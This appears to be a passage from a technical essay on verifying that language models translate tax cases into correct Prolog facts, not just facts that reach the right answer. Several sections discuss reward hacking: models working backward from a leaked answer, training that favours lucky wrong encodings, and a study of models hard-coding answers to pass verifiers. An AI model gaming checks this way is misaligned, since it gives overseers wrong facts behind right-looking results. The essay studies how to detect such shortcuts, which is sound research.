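Necessity is about 0.96 when p is 90% and p0 is 1%, and zero when both are 90%. As training went on, the measure separated these models from ones trained without the answer on all three puzzles. That was a fairly easy test, because the answer stayed in the prompt when the reasoning was removed, so it doesn't show that the measure would detect a model that had remembered the answer. The reasoning in the training examples was also correct, so a model can score low even when every step is true.

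Neither method transfers neatly to fact encodings. The program always calculates the tax from the encoded facts, so the encoding is always necessary, and one could test only the reasoning before it. SARA's stories are short, and a capable model may encode one correctly with almost no reasoning, so early success would be poor evidence of cheating. Wang and colleagues expect a model trained against their detector to learn to evade it, though they didn't test this.

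The wrong-answer test they used to label their examples is easier to adapt. A team can have the model encode Maria's story several times each with a claim of $3,100, a claim of $3,300, and no amount. The facts should be equally accurate in all three conditions. If a third person appears mainly when the question mentions $3,100, the model is using the amount.

### Encoding first and asking afterwards

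It is simpler to withhold the answer than to detect its use. SARA's design makes this easy, because Holzenberger and colleagues translated each story into facts and each question into a separate query, such as `tax(alice, 2017, Amount)`. A team can give the two jobs to different models:

```
1. The encoder receives the story and the list of allowed predicates.
   It does not receive the question, the gold answer or the solver.
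2. A parser checks the encoding and returns syntax errors only.
3. The system saves the encoding and blocks further changes.
4. A second model turns each question into a query.
   It can read the names used in the encoding but cannot edit the facts.
5. The statute program runs every query on the saved encoding.
6. The system logs each solver call, with the facts, query and result.
```

Freezing the facts makes it possible to test the same encoding with several questions. The table applies the earlier heating grant ($100 per person) and the benefit for people who earn less than $39,000 to Maria's faithful encoding and to the three wrong ones that give the right tax.

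| Encoding | Tax | Heating grant | Gets the benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of household, two people, $40,000 (faithful) | $3,100 | $200 | No |
| Single, three people, $40,000 | $3,100 | $300 | No |
| Single, two people, $38,000 | $3,100 | $200 | Yes |
| Head of household, one person, $38,000 | $3,100 | $100 | Yes |

Each wrong encoding fails at least one of the new questions. If the model could revise the facts between questions, it could give Maria three people for the tax and two for the grant, and pass both. The extra questions need gold answers, but a team that has gold facts can compute these answers by running the program on those facts.

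The log is meant to show whether the encoder reached the solver when it should not have. If it did, the log will contain a series of calls in which one entry changes at a time until the amount matches. For agents that are allowed to use the solver, the log is the main evidence of what they did. It can be far too long to read by hand. One open model in *DAR* used an average of 401,000 tokens per case with one of the tool setups. But a script can flag every case where the facts changed after the solver had returned a result. Some of those changes will be legitimate corrections, for instance when a negative tax leads the model to reread the wages.

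The case for this procedure rests on argument, since there appears to be no published comparison on statutes between encoders that see the question and encoders that don't. The experiment would be easy to run, because the same model could encode the same stories both ways and people could check the facts in the encodings that pass.

### What the encoder loses

Some facts matter only for certain questions. A question about employment tax may depend on who employed whom and the dates of individual payments, while Maria's income tax depends only on her wages for the year. An encoder that isn't given the question has to record every fact that any rule might use. If it gets each fact right 98% of the time and errors are independent, an encoding with 5 facts is entirely right 90% of the time, and one with 20 facts only 67% of the time.

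The names in the query must also match those in the encoding. One SARA query tests whether a provision applies to Alice, her home and the year 2018, and the word `home` in that query must be the name the encoder used. The second model therefore needs to read the encoding.

A reasonable compromise is to tell the encoder the topic and the year but no amount or claim. Kordjamshidi and colleagues come close to this in their numeric prompt. They explain that the question will be about how much tax a person owes in a given year, and they request all the financial information in the story. The translators' accuracy on the numeric cases therefore didn't depend on an amount in the question.

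A capable model that is told only the question's topic can still calculate the income tax itself if it knows the law. Withholding the text of the statute from the encoder makes this harder. SARA's edited rules also often give different results from current US law, so a model that relies on its knowledge of real tax law will often aim for the wrong amount.

### Lucky encodings still win

Withholding the expected answer stops a model from working backward from it, but training still rewards any encoding that happens to produce that answer, even if the encoded facts are wrong. Training pushed the model that usually recorded Maria as single away from the correct household size, and this did not require the model to see the expected answer of $3,100.

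Repeated training on the same cases also works like a slow series of retries. In DEONTICBENCH's reinforcement learning stage, the model went through the training cases five times and wrote five programs per case each time, for a total of 25 scored attempts per case. A model can learn from such scores which facts pass for a particular case. Leaving the expected answer out of the prompt then doesn't keep it from the model, because the model's weights already encode it.

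New stories for each pass would make individual cases harder to memorize, but they wouldn't stop the model from recording every head of household as single with an extra person. The model loses reward for this only when the same frozen facts are also used to answer a question like the one about the heating grant.

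## Checking encoded facts against the text of the case

Testing Maria's frozen facts with several questions exposes the invented third person only if one of the questions depends on household size. Comparing the encoding with the story is a more direct check. Suppose the story says: "Maria is unmarried and lives with her nine-year-old daughter, Ana. She earned $40,000 this year and $38,000 last year. Her mother, Rosa, visits on Sundays."

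It is most important to check the encodings that gave the right answer. Wrong facts also caused about half of the failures that Dou and colleagues analysed on SARA's tax amounts, but an outcome-only reward already rejects those encodings.

### Matching an encoding with gold facts

In the stricter design, the model enters plain facts and the program works out the filing status. The gold facts and a model's encoding might then look like this:

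```
gold:    income(job).  earner(job, maria).  amount(job, 40000).
         unmarried(maria).  lives_with(ana, maria).  age(ana, 9).
         child(ana, maria).

model:   income(e1).  earner(e1, maria).  amount(e1, 40000).
         unmarried(maria).  lives_with(girl, maria).  age(girl, 9).
         lives_with(rosa, maria).
```

The model left out that Ana is Maria's child and wrongly encoded Rosa as living in the home. The program therefore treats Maria as single with three people in her household and computes a tax of $3,100.

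Only one line is identical in the two versions, because the names of events and people are arbitrary. A comparison must first pair the names, here `e1` with `job` and `girl` with `ana`. A short program can try the possible pairings and keep the one that makes the most lines match. It then compares the arguments, meaning who earned the income, how much it was, and who lives with whom. A model that swapped the payer and the recipient of a payment would get the event right and both arguments wrong.

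*Precision* is the share of the model's lines that match a gold line, and *recall* is the share of gold lines that the model found. Both are 6/7 here, or 86%. Without the false line about Rosa, precision would rise to 100%, but the tax would be $3,300 and the encoding would lose the reward.

An encoding that misdescribes Maria's family can still score an 86% match. Precision and recall help a team see which kinds of fact are wrong, but they can't replace the all-or-nothing test of faithfulness. Scores on the two standards can differ widely. In one of the tests by Holzenberger and Van Durme, a system had to find the phrases in a subsection of the tax code that stand for people, years or amounts, and group those that stand for the same thing. Its average F1, which combines precision and recall, was about 55%, but it got only 16.4% of subsections entirely right.

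An amount that the model only has to copy from the case should match the text exactly. Holzenberger and Van Durme scored names and dates by exact match but gave dollar amounts the same loose tolerance as final answers, so last year's $38,000 would count as correct when this year's amount is $40,000.

### Different encodings of the same facts

Strict matching also rejects some faithful encodings. If Maria earned her $40,000 in two payments of $20,000, one encoder might record two events and another a single total. Jurayj and colleagues gave their models solved cases as examples, all following one set of conventions. This probably reduces such differences but can't remove them.

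A team can convert both encodings to a common form before comparing them, for example by adding up payments from the same employer in the same year. It can also write bridging rules, such as one that derives household size from the list of people who live together, and treat two encodings as equivalent if each implies everything relevant in the other. Neither method must discard a distinction that a provision depends on. Adding up payments is harmless for income tax, but it removes information needed to apply a rule about the date of each payment.

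A person should read the remaining mismatches and, when the model's encoding is faithful to the text, add it to the case's list of accepted encodings.

### Where the annotations come from

Holzenberger and Van Durme's 2021 study made comparisons below the level of the final answer possible on SARA. It divided statutory reasoning into four tasks:

1. *Argument identification* marks the phrases in a statute whose meaning changes from case to case, such as "a taxpayer".
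2. *Argument coreference* determines which of those phrases refer to the same person or thing.
3. *Structure extraction* records how subsections depend on each other. For example, the taxpayer in one subsection may be the dependent in another.
4. *Argument instantiation* fills the slots with values from a case and decides whether the subsection applies.

Only the fourth task involves the case. Besides annotating values by hand, Holzenberger and Van Durme ran SARA's Prolog program on the gold facts to produce values for every combination of subsection and training case, which gave them 210 times as much training data. Once a team has gold facts and a correct program, it can produce reference values for the intermediate steps with almost no extra work.

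The models of the time were bad at filling slots. The best got 37.5% of names, dates and other text values right. On dollar amounts, the best language model predicted the same number for every case. The yes/no results show how little an answer score can reveal. The test set had 50 pairs of stories with opposite answers. The best model answered 59 of the 100 questions correctly, but it gave the same answer to both stories in 39 pairs, which guarantees one right answer per pair. It got both stories right in only 10 pairs.

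In 2023, the same two researchers treated the translation of SARA's stories as information extraction, the established task of turning text into structured records. In *Connecting Symbolic Statutory Reasoning with Legal Information Extraction*, they found that better extraction led to better answers from the Prolog program. But a correlation across many cases doesn't identify the cases where bad extraction led to a right answer.

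Later work on SARA has mostly gone back to scoring answers, although the gold facts needed to measure how often a right answer comes from wrong facts have been public for years. Jurayj and colleagues, for example, say that once the statutes are in Prolog, the model's job is to extract tax-relevant events, but they don't score the events it extracts.

### Gold programs with errors of their own

Reference programs need the same check, since at least one program with compensating errors passed DEONTICBENCH's answer-based filter. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) examined a SARA case in which Alice's father, Bob, is her dependent. The statute allows $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent. The program gives Alice no allowance but counts Bob twice, because it finds two proofs that he is a dependent, so it still reaches the correct total of $4,000. When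 Xiao and Cai removed one of the proofs, the total fell to $2,000 and the tax changed.

This is a direct observation of errors that cancel on statutory text. It doesn't show how common they are, since Xiao and Cai selected the cases they examined closely. The program's error was in how it counted Bob, so it could describe the family accurately and still get the exemption wrong. When a model writes the rules as well as the facts, the comparison should include intermediate results, such as the list of people who received an allowance.

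Another reference program correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a stated tax follows from the case. But its tax brackets have no lower income limits, so it also derives two other amounts for the same return.

### Citing the words that support each fact

Gold facts exist only for annotated cases. For other cases, a team can require the model to quote the story for every entry.

| Entry | Cited words | Does the story support it? |
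|---|---|---|
| This year's wages are $40,000 | "earned $40,000 this year" | Yes |
| This year's wages are $38,000 | "$38,000 last year" | No, wrong year |
| Rosa lives with Maria | "visits on Sundays" | No |
| Ana lived with Maria all year | "lives with her nine-year-old daughter" | Not established |

Ordinary code can confirm that the cited words occur in the story, which they do in all four rows. Someone still has to judge whether those words support the entry, but that takes much less time than searching the whole story. A total may need several citations. If Maria had two jobs, the model should cite both wages and leave the addition to the program.

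The last row is the hardest to judge because the entry may well be true. *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, a 2026 paper on judging formal translations of sentences, accepts an added detail if it holds in every situation the sentence describes. A translation of "A man sleeps" may add that the man is a person but not that he is old. By this test, an encoder may record that Ana is a person but not that she lived with Maria all year.

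A system that accepts only encoded facts supported by the text will miss some right answers. *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models reached higher accuracy on contract language by relying on assumptions that the text did not support. A solver that used only the formal version of the contract language often left conclusions undecided. A statutory system could let the model make unsupported assumptions if it labels them as inferred, so that a reviewer or the taxpayer can confirm them.

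Citing the text for each entry doesn't reveal missing facts. The encoding with Rosa in the home never mentions that Ana is Maria's child, so there is no entry to cite. In SARA's Prolog, a missing fact can matter as much as a false one, because the rules treat an exception as absent if the program can't prove it. Also going through the story phrase by phrase to find the entry that records each one would expose this omission, because no entry records the word "daughter".

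### A second encoding by another reader

To check an encoding without gold facts, a second person or model can encode the story, seeing neither the gold answer nor the first encoding. Code then compares the two sets of facts, and a reviewer looks only at the differences.

Some evidence supports hiding the first encoding. Xiao and Cai asked three models how much of a couple's property would remain open to creditors under US bankruptcy exemptions. The benchmark supplied intermediate amounts as solved steps, and some of them were too low. With these amounts in the prompt, Haiku 5.5 answered 50 of 69 questions correctly, and the other two models answered 66 and 65. Without them, all three models answered all 69 correctly. A reader who starts from someone else's draft could inherit its mistakes in the same way.

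The closest published test on statutes compares answers rather than facts. Jurayj and colleagues accept an answer only if two independent runs of the same model agree on it, and they tested this check with and without the gold statutes. When the model wrote only the facts, o4-mini, a small reasoning model, selected five solved examples for it by ranking the other 99 cases on how closely their logical structure resembled that of the new case. A program that crashed or ran for more than ten seconds counted as no answer.

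| GPT-4.1 on 100 tax cases | Right | Wrong | No accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes rules and facts, one run | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| Same, two runs must agree | 26 | 5 | 69 |
| Model writes facts for gold statutes, one run | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| Same, two runs must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 |

Without gold statutes, requiring agreement raised the share of accepted answers that were right from 56% to 84%, but it also discarded a third of the right answers. With gold statutes, the share rose only from 92% to 94%.

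The statute program was fixed and correct, so the five wrong answers in the last row must have come from mistakes in what the model wrote about the case. Two unrelated mistakes would rarely lead to the same wrong tax to the dollar, so the model probably misread these cases in the same way twice.

Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each system would cost a company that paid for its errors. The company pays $270 whenever the system doesn't answer, the full excess when the tax is too high, and 20% of the shortfall when the tax is too low by more than $5,000 or 10%, whichever is larger. Encoding a false household member therefore adds no cost if the tax is right. Requiring agreement cut the average cost for GPT-4.1 with gold statutes from $248 to $40 per case. The lowest cost was $15.78, for GPT-5. The paper's discussion attributes this figure to two agreeing runs, but its results table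 lists it for a single run and $29.28 for two.

The choice of second reader isn't obvious either. Given gold statutes and examples, DeepSeek-V3 got 78 cases right, while DeepSeek-R1, which is built for long reasoning, got 40. GPT-4.1 also did better than the reasoning model o3, 87 to 81. Jurayj and colleagues write that models without extended reasoning were consistently better at this task, but in their smallest pair the reasoning model did better, 47 to 42.

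### Agreement on answers and agreement on facts

Two runs can agree on $3,100 when one describes Maria correctly and the other adds Rosa to her household. Suppose a model encodes a story faithfully 70% of the time, writes "single, three people" 10% of the time, and otherwise gets a different tax. One in eight of the encodings that give the right tax is unfaithful. For runs that give the right tax, the table shows what happens if the team runs the model twice and keeps the first encoding whenever the two runs agree.

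| How the wrong encodings arise | One run | Answers agree | Facts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, independently in each run | 12.5% unfaithful | 12.5% | 2% |
| Always in the same stories | 12.5% unfaithful | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Requiring the two runs to agree on the answer removes wrong answers but does not change the share of right answers that are unfaithful. Requiring them to agree on the facts helps a great deal in the first row, because both runs write "single, three people" only 1% of the time, but the team then keeps 50% of the cases instead of 64%.

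In the second row, neither kind of agreement helps. This row includes a model trained to record every head of household as single with an extra person, and two models that learned this error from the same examples. The second reader should therefore be a person or a model with different training, at least for a sample of cases. These percentages follow from the assumptions, and nobody has measured where a model trained on statutes would fall between the two rows.

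### Translating the facts back into prose

Another way to check an encoding is to translate it back into ordinary sentences. Someone who can't read Prolog, such as Maria herself, could easily compare "Three people live in Maria's household: Maria, a girl aged nine and Rosa" with the text of the case.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a longer version of this check on 227 rules from the Texas traffic and wildlife codes. A model translated each rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. Before any repair, a solver found the two logical versions equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the legal code.

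Passing the solver's equivalence test was a modest sign that a formalization was faithful to its rule. A separate language model compared each original rule with the English version made from its logic. It found a contradiction or an unrelated meaning in 15% of the rules that passed the test and 24% of those that failed. One of the researchers also read 25 formalizations without knowing the solver's verdicts, and found a wrong detail in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed. So 8 of the 11 failures were false alarms, though the sample is very small.

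Amrollahi and colleagues point out that the test can't detect an omission that carries through every step. This limit is more serious for facts than the Texas figures suggest. If the first encoding wrongly puts Rosa in the household, the English version will mention three residents, and encoding that English will produce three residents again. The two encodings will match, and the error will go undetected because the solver never compares either of them with the story. Checking facts therefore depends on comparing the English version with the original story, and the second translation into logic adds little.

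Ordinary code can translate the encoded facts into English, since each predicate needs only one sentence template. This is safer than asking a model, which may correct errors as it translates. *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' mathematical proofs into a formal language, has a similar problem. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often, a student's mistake kept the formal version from compiling, and the system's repair loop corrected the mistake despite instructions to keep the student's meaning. Similarly, a model that can see the text of the case while it turns "single, three people" into prose might describe a mother and her daughter instead.

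Whoever compares the prose with the story can use a checklist of errors, such as the one in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, which includes arguments in the wrong order, a property attached to the wrong person, and one name used for two people. If a model makes the comparison, the order of the checklist may affect its verdicts. On the traffic rules, GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the first step 84% of the time when Amrollahi and colleagues told it to examine the three translation steps in order and stop at the first error, but 9% of the time when they asked it to consider all three together.

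### How many passing encodings to read

A team that wants to know how many of its passing encodings are unfaithful can draw some at random and have people read them. If the true share is p, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is

```
(1 - p)^n
```

If 1% of passing encodings were unfaithful, a random sample of 300 would include no unfaithful ones about 5% of the time. So if reviewers read such a sample and find none, the 95% upper limit on the unfaithful share is about 1%. When reviewers find none in a sample of n encodings, 3/n is a good approximation of this limit for n of 300 or more.

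| Encodings read | Unfaithful ones found | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

Reading 300 encodings at five minutes each takes 25 hours, a small effort compared with most training runs. The result holds only for the model that produced the sample, so a team should draw a new sample after further training.

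The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every unfaithful encoding. If they catch four out of five, the limit after a clean sample of 300 rises to about 1.2%. Mixing in a few encodings with known errors would show how many they miss. Reviewers should also not see the computed tax, since a correct total may make them less careful.

Even when the upper limit on the overall share of unfaithful encodings is low, the share in a small group can be high. If heads of household make up 5% of the cases, a sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. If all 15 are encoded faithfully, that shows only that the share of unfaithful encodings in that group is probably below 18%. The counting procedure run before training shows which groups have systematic collisions, and those groups should have larger samples of their own.

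### Reporting answers and facts side by side

The share of cases with the right answer is *answer accuracy*. The share with both the right answer and a faithful encoding could be called *faithful-answer accuracy*, and a report on a training run should give the two together. Here are two invented models, each tested on 1,000 cases:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 870 | 910 |
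| Unfaithful encodings in a random sample of 300 right answers | 6 | 45 |
| Answer accuracy | 87.0% | 91.0% |
| Faithful-answer accuracy (estimated) | 85.3% | 77.4% |

Model B gets more answers right, but about 15% of its right answers come from wrong facts. Sampling error can't explain the difference, because the 95% range for Model B's faithful-answer accuracy is roughly 74% to 81%.

Reviewers should also read some of the failures, since a faithful encoding can fail because of an error outside the model, such as a faulty scorer. Xiao and Cai found that LegalBench's scorer for SARA's tax amounts deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. It also can't accept a correct answer of zero. When they fixed both faults and rescored the same model outputs, the number of accepted answers rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

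The reference program for another tax benchmark, RuleArena, omitted an instruction to replace a negative amount with zero, which made 27 of the 300 gold answers wrong. One response from Haiku 5.5 correctly replaced the amount with zero but still matched the wrong gold answer, because its other calculations offset the difference. The response lost its credit when Xiao and Cai corrected the reference.

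## Testing encodings by changing the case or the law

When Xiao and Cai corrected a fault in RuleArena's reference program, they exposed a response whose errors had happened to match that fault. A team can look for such coincidences deliberately with a *perturbation test*, which changes the case or the law in a known way and checks whether the answer changes as it should. The test works because errors that cancel out in one case may not cancel out in another.

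The team can change the law and run the saved encoding again. Maria's circumstances stay the same, so a faithful encoding is still faithful. If the team changes the case instead, the model has to encode a new story, and the team catches a mistake in the first encoding only if the model repeats it.

### Which changes expose which errors

Maria's story still mentions her mother Rosa, who visits on Sundays, and last year's wages of $38,000. Each wrong encoding in the table gives the correct tax of $3,100 in the original case. The other columns show the tax if the model makes the same mistake again, with wrong taxes in bold.

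| How the model encodes the case | Original | Wages of $60,000 | Second child | Allowance of $2,500 | No child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | $3,100 | $5,100 | $2,900 | $3,000 | $3,500 |
| Single, with Rosa in the household | $3,100 | $5,100 | $2,900 | **$2,950** | **$3,300** |
| Single with an extra person, but only for heads of household | $3,100 | $5,100 | $2,900 | **$2,950** | $3,500 |
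| Single, with last year's wages | $3,100 | **$3,100** | $2,900 | $3,000 | **$3,300** |
| Children left out, with last year's wages | $3,100 | **$3,100** | **$3,100** | **$3,050** | **$3,300** |
| Children left out, allowance doubled | $3,100 | $5,100 | **$3,100** | $3,000 | **$3,300** |

Raising Maria's wages to $60,000 exposes a model that copies last year's figure, but it exposes neither "single, three people" nor the doubled allowance. For "single, three people", the reason is easy to see if a stands for the allowance per person:

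```
wrong tax - correct tax = ((5000 + 2a) - (3000 + 3a)) / 10
                        = (2000 - a) / 10
```

The wages cancel out, so no pay rise can reveal the error. The difference is zero only when the allowance is $2,000.

Changing the allowance to $2,500 per person won't reveal the doubling error if the model doubles the new figure too. If the model keeps its old rule of $4,000 per person, it computes a tax of $3,100 instead of $3,000, which reveals the error.

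Removing the child exposes every cancelling error that the model repeats. Without a child at home, Maria is single and lives alone, so "single" is now true and no longer offsets another error. The change does not expose the rewrite in the third row, which applies only to heads of household, because Maria is no longer one. To detect that rewrite, the team has to keep her a head of household and change the allowance or the deduction.

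A useful test therefore has to give different answers for the wrong fact and the true one. If the model writes six for the age of Maria's nine-year-old, none of the changes in the table will reveal the error, but adding a credit for children under eight would.

### Asking for intermediate amounts

A team can also ask for the amounts that lead to the tax, without changing anything.

| Encoding | Taxable income | Standard deduction | Household allowance | People |
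|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $31,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | 2 |
| Single, three people | $31,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 | 3 |
| Single, two people, $38,000 | $31,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | 2 |
| Head of household, one person, $38,000 | $31,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 | 1 |
| One person, doubled allowance | $31,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 | 1 |

Asking for taxable income is useless here, since the tax is 10% of it. Asking for both the standard deduction and the number of people exposes all four wrong encodings. Many of SARA's yes/no questions already ask about a single provision, such as the size of an exemption, so a team working with SARA would already have some questions to start from.

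Comparing amounts also avoids the difficulty of matching facts line by line. An encoding that records Maria's $40,000 as two payments of $20,000 gives the same results in all these tests as one that records it as a single payment.

### Spurious programs in semantic parsing

Researchers in *semantic parsing*, which turns sentences into programs a computer can run, have worked on this problem for at least a decade. They often had questions and answers to train on but no reference programs. They call a wrong program that gives the right answer a *spurious program*.

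In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) studied questions about Wikipedia tables. One table lists an athlete's results, and the question is where the athlete last finished first. A correct program finds the last row with position "1st" and returns its venue, Thailand. A spurious one takes the year in the bottom row, 2008, subtracts one, and returns the venue for 2007, which is also Thailand. Their search found about 25,000 programs per question that gave the right answer.

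To tell these programs apart, they made up new tables by redrawing the cells in each column, and asked crowd workers to answer the same question for the new tables. Workers could answer for only a few tables, so the researchers generated 30 per question and chose the five that would leave the least uncertainty about the correct program:

```
uncertainty left = (1/Q) * sum of F * log(F)
```

Programs that give the same results on all 30 tables form a group, and Q is the number of groups. Groups that can't be distinguished using only the chosen tables form a batch, and F is the number of groups in each batch.

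The formula works for changes in the law too. Of the 27 combinations of readings counted earlier, four give $3,100, and one of those is faithful. If all four are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the allowance rises to $2,500, one combination gives $2,950, two give $3,000 and one gives $3,050, which leaves half a bit. Raising the head-of-household deduction to $5,500 instead leaves one bit. Testing the two changes separately and combining the results identifies the faithful encoding. But if the team makes both changes at once, the faithful encoding and "single, three people" both give the correct tax of $2,950, because the differences produced by the two increases cancel out.

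Pasupat and Liang used crowd workers' answers to rule out 92.1% of the spurious programs for questions where some correct program survived the filtering. Perfect answers for the five tables would have ruled out 98.3%.

The next step was to base the reward on several tests. In *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Abstract Examples*, Goldman, Latcinnik and colleagues (2017) worked with true-or-false statements about pictures of coloured shapes. Each statement came with four pictures, and they rewarded a program only if it was right about all four. This cut the chance of passing by luck from 1/2 to 1/16. A parser trained with a separate reward for each picture was right about all four pictures for 11.2% of statements, compared with 67.4% for their best model.

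The figure of 1/16 assumes that lucky passes are independent of one another. If four versions of Maria's story differed only in the wages, the encoding "single, three people" would pass all four.

A stricter reward is also harder to get. Goldman and colleagues first trained the parser on examples generated from 106 hand-annotated sentence patterns, and during the main training they kept a store of program patterns that had worked. Without either, the parser judged only 7.1% of statements correctly on all four pictures.

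To evaluate database queries written by models, Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, generated many random databases, kept a small set that exercised most parts of the reference query, and ran each model's query on the whole set. Their verdicts on the models' queries were right in all 100 examples they checked by hand, whereas the benchmark's existing metric rejected 2.5% of correct queries on average and 8.1% in the worst case. The statutory equivalent would be a small set of changes to the law that together affect every rule the case depends on.

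Two later methods don't need answers for the changed inputs. In *Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing*, Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2021) paired sentences that share a phrase, such as "a yellow object above a black object", and gave the parser an extra reward for translating the phrase the same way in both. They also redesigned the programming language, because the original forced the parser to translate some phrases differently in different sentences.

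On the development set of the same picture dataset, the new language raised the share of statements judged correctly on all four pictures from 64.8% to 73.6%, and adding the reward raised it to 75.9%, so most of the gain came from the language. For statutes, this suggests choosing predicates so that "lives with her daughter" produces the same facts in every case. The reward is riskier because it favors consistency, and a model can be consistent while always wrongly encoding a head of household as a single person with an extra relative.

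Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, used a vote to filter out spurious programs. They collected the programs that gave the right answer to a training example and ran them on about 80 pictures from similar examples. The most common result for each picture became the reference, and they discarded any program that agreed with fewer than 80% of the references. The filter raised the average share of test statements that the model got right on all four pictures from 74.0% to 75.2%. In 30 examples labelled by hand, 99.5% of the discarded programs were spurious, but the filter caught only 40% of the spurious programs.

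The vote fails when the majority is wrong, as in one example where the programs disagreed about "exactly two" and "at least two". Giving more weight to programs with a higher probability under the model made the trained parser worse than using no filter. Lee and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which spurious programs gain weight as training goes on. If a model usually writes "single, three people" for Maria, that encoding would outvote the faithful ones.

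### Isomorphic Perturbation Testing

In all this work, the model writes a program to run on given data, whereas in a statutory system it usually writes the data for a given program. This difference matters less for a recent test of models trained with RLVR, because the test checks for answers the model has written directly into its output.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles about trains. The model sees descriptions of each train's cars and is told which trains go east. It must write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An ordinary checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the given directions. But a model can pass this check without finding a general rule by listing `eastbound(train0)` and so on for each eastbound train.

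*Isomorphic Perturbation Testing* checks each output twice, once on the original puzzle and once on a copy with every train and car renamed. Colours and other properties stay the same, so a real rule still works. An output that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a shortcut.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
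| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more real rules and more shortcuts. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote a shortcut that looked like a rule, but its condition only listed particular cars.

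Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with RLVR take shortcuts. None of the models trained without RLVR took any, but two of the three Olmo models trained with it did not either, and the researchers could only presume how OpenAI's models were trained.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the checker with new names. In the first run, the scores from both checkers rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept rising while the score with new names levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. So changing the names, which takes almost no effort, was enough to stop this kind of shortcut from developing.

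Changing names would reveal less in a statutory run. If the model writes the rules and includes the line `tax(maria, 3100)`, running them on gold facts that give Maria another name would expose that line. But the fact encoding "single, three people" gives $3,100 whatever her name is, so renaming her would not expose it.

### Changed cases and rules on SARA

The closest work on real statutes is SARA+, a set of altered SARA cases that Kordjamshidi and colleagues built as a follow-up to their quiz testing whether models had memorized the dataset. In one version, GPT-5.2 changed numbers in the statutes, both in the text and in the Prolog program. In another, it changed the amounts in each story and its gold facts by up to 30%. A third version combined both changes. The Prolog program then computed the new answers, and people checked the new rules and some of the cases.

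The table averages the results over the 12 models in the study, which either answered directly or wrote Prolog facts for the hand-written program.

| Average accuracy | Original | Case changed | Rules changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts, direct | 58.3% | 52.9% | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| Tax amounts, Prolog | 82.9% | 79.2% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Yes/no with numbers, direct | 93.2% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 78.1% |
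| Yes/no with numbers, Prolog | 94.1% | 94.6% | 93.5% | 92.2% |

The Prolog setup held up better on average, and Kordjamshidi and colleagues recommend it for that reason. Results varied by model, however. On tax amounts in the Prolog setup, GPT-5 improved from 83% to 89% in all three versions, while o4-mini fell from 85% to between 68% and 70%.

These scores measure robustness, not whether the facts behind a right answer were true. Like raising Maria's wages, changing amounts by up to 30% doesn't directly change anyone's marital status or dependents, so an error in filing status that cancels out in the original case can still cancel out after the change.

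The version with changed rules could have revealed more. The stories were the same and the program applied the law, so the correct facts were the same too. Yet o4-mini's accuracy on tax amounts fell from 85% to 69%. If it had used identical encodings both times, at least 16% of the cases would have had an encoding that passed under the old rules and failed under the new ones, as expected from a collision. But the model may have written different facts the second time, and the accuracy figures alone don't show whether it did. Running the saved encodings under both sets of rules would resolve this without further calls to the model, and would give the first direct estimate of collisions on SARA.

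### Metamorphic testing of tax software

All these tests on statutes need the correct answer for each changed case. Software engineers call the difficulty of getting that answer the *oracle problem*. *Metamorphic testing* avoids this problem by checking how two outputs relate. For example, if two taxpayers are identical except that one is blind, the blind taxpayer should not owe more, whatever the exact amounts.

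Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software*, worked with tax experts to write 16 such relations for US federal income tax. They tested four yearly versions of OpenTaxSolver, an open-source program. Their tool invents a taxpayer, makes a variant, runs both and records a failure if the results break the relation by more than $1. It stops trying variants of the same taxpayer after 90 passes in a row, which counts as very strong evidence that at least 95% of the variants would pass:

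```
log(100) / -log(0.95) = 89.8
```

The 2018 and 2019 versions passed every test, but the two later ones did not. In 2020, couples filing jointly with incomes above $56,844 could not receive the earned income tax credit, so claiming it should not have changed their result, but it did in all 18,258 tests.

Married people filing separately were not eligible for the credit in 2020 either, and the program failed 16,381 of 19,936 tests of that rule. The 2021 version still lacked the eligibility check, but it passed every test for this group because the law had changed to make them eligible. Maria's invented household member is the reverse case, an error that is harmless until the law changes.

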